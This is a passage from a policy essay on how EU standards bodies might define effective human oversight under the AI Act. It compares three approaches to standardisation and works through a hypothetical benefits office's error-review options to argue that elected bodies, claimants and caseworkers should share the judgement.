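Small businesses are less enthusiastic. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a sponsored press release, the association SMEunited warns that the proposal risks limiting small firms' role to standards that support EU legislation. The AI Act's harmonised standards are of that type, so this complaint has little bearing on human oversight. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), from SMEunited and two other organisations, called for stronger representation, though it welcomed the proposal's aims.

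Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. Even if they agree quickly, the regulation is unlikely to change who writes the first oversight standard. Mistakes about participation would also do more harm if standards were written faster, because a claimants' organisation that needs nine months to get its documents would miss a larger part of the process.

### Three ways to write a standard

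In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt distinguish three approaches standards bodies could take when a clause requires a value judgement. These approaches would lead to very different clauses on missed errors.

The committee could define the terms itself, for example by requiring overseers to catch at least 60% of seeded errors. Such a requirement would be easy to apply, but the committee has no democratic mandate to choose the number, and technical debates tend to exclude non-experts.

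A standard could instead follow existing consensus and call for "an appropriate level of error detection in line with accepted practice". Laux and colleagues examined the history of one major standards body and found that it had usually taken this approach. They warn that it can create a false sense of safety, since a consensus can be wrong or may not exist. If there is no consensus, the company that develops or uses the software ends up deciding what "appropriate" means.

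They prefer a third approach, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting. For example, a standard might require the provider to publish the share of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals that overseers catch at a stated workload. Whoever has the legitimacy to decide in a particular place would then judge whether that share is high enough.

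This approach seems the best fit for JTC 21, because the Commission's checklist already calls for reproducible tests, and in it the Commission tells committees not to interpret the law. It also resembles the procedural rule of testing, publishing and justifying, except that the provider does more of the testing. The weakness of disclosure is that a town council that receives a 90-page test report may have nobody who can understand it, and a family facing eviction can't choose a different benefits office.

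### How many missed errors are acceptable?

The benefits office can serve as a test of how to divide the work. Suppose its software proposes 1,000 refusals a month, 200 of them wrong, and 9,000 approvals, 300 of them wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the overseers never change a correct recommendation. Researchers test three ways of reviewing the files and get the following results.

| Review time | Caseworkers needed | Wrongful refusals missed | Wrongful approvals missed |
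|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes for every file | 3 | 128 | 192 |
| Seven minutes for every file | 10 | 86 | 129 |
| 18 minutes for refusals, one for approvals | 4 | 40 | 240 |

Experts can produce this table, estimate its margins of error and look for better options. JTC 21 can standardise the test so that results from different products are comparable. But the table doesn't show which option is best.

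Spending seven minutes on every file leaves the fewest errors, 215 compared with 280 for the option that concentrates on refusals. Concentrating on refusals needs six fewer caseworkers, and it does less harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Experiments can't determine the right ratio, so someone has to judge how bad it is for a person to lose rent money compared with the public making a payment it shouldn't have made.

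Claimants can improve that judgement because they know how decisions affect them. A council might at first assume that a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful approval. Claimants could then point out that the office reclaims wrongful payments a year later, after families have spent the money, so many wrongful approvals turn into debts. If this persuaded the council to lower the ratio to two, spending seven minutes on every file would do less harm, and the question would be whether the improvement is worth six more salaries.

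Caseworkers and their representatives can check whether the figures are realistic. They would know, for instance, that 18 minutes per refusal is impossible on the first Monday of the month, when most claims arrive. They should also have a say in what follows a poor result, since an office could otherwise discipline individuals instead of hiring staff.

An elected body should make the final choice of ratio and budget, because that choice determines who bears the losses and who pays to prevent them. For housing benefit, that body would probably be the national parliament or the town council. EU legislators, or the Commission through guidelines, could set a minimum so that a town short of money couldn't take "effectively" to mean almost nothing. A bank has no elected council, so legislators or a supervisory authority would have to set the acceptable level for credit scoring.

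Elected bodies, too, may neglect missed refusals, because most voters don't claim housing benefit and the budget includes the cost of caseworkers but not the number of missed refusals. Publishing that number would make them harder to ignore. Courts must also be able to intervene. If most of the 40 missed refusals concerned migrants, for example, a majority vote for the cheaper option would not settle whether the office was respecting their fundamental rights.

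Measuring is not entirely separate from judging either. Before the test, somebody has to decide what counts as an error and which errors to plant. If the researchers plant only arithmetic mistakes, they won't learn how many caseworkers overlook a family loan that the software treated as income. Claimants and caseworkers should therefore help choose the test cases as well as comment on the results.

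Responsibility for defining human agency should be divided differently. Experts can measure a chatbot's effects, but people, rather than an official body, should decide which forms of dependence are bad for them. Legislators should therefore decide only what an office must offer, such as a staffed counter and a real chance to appeal.
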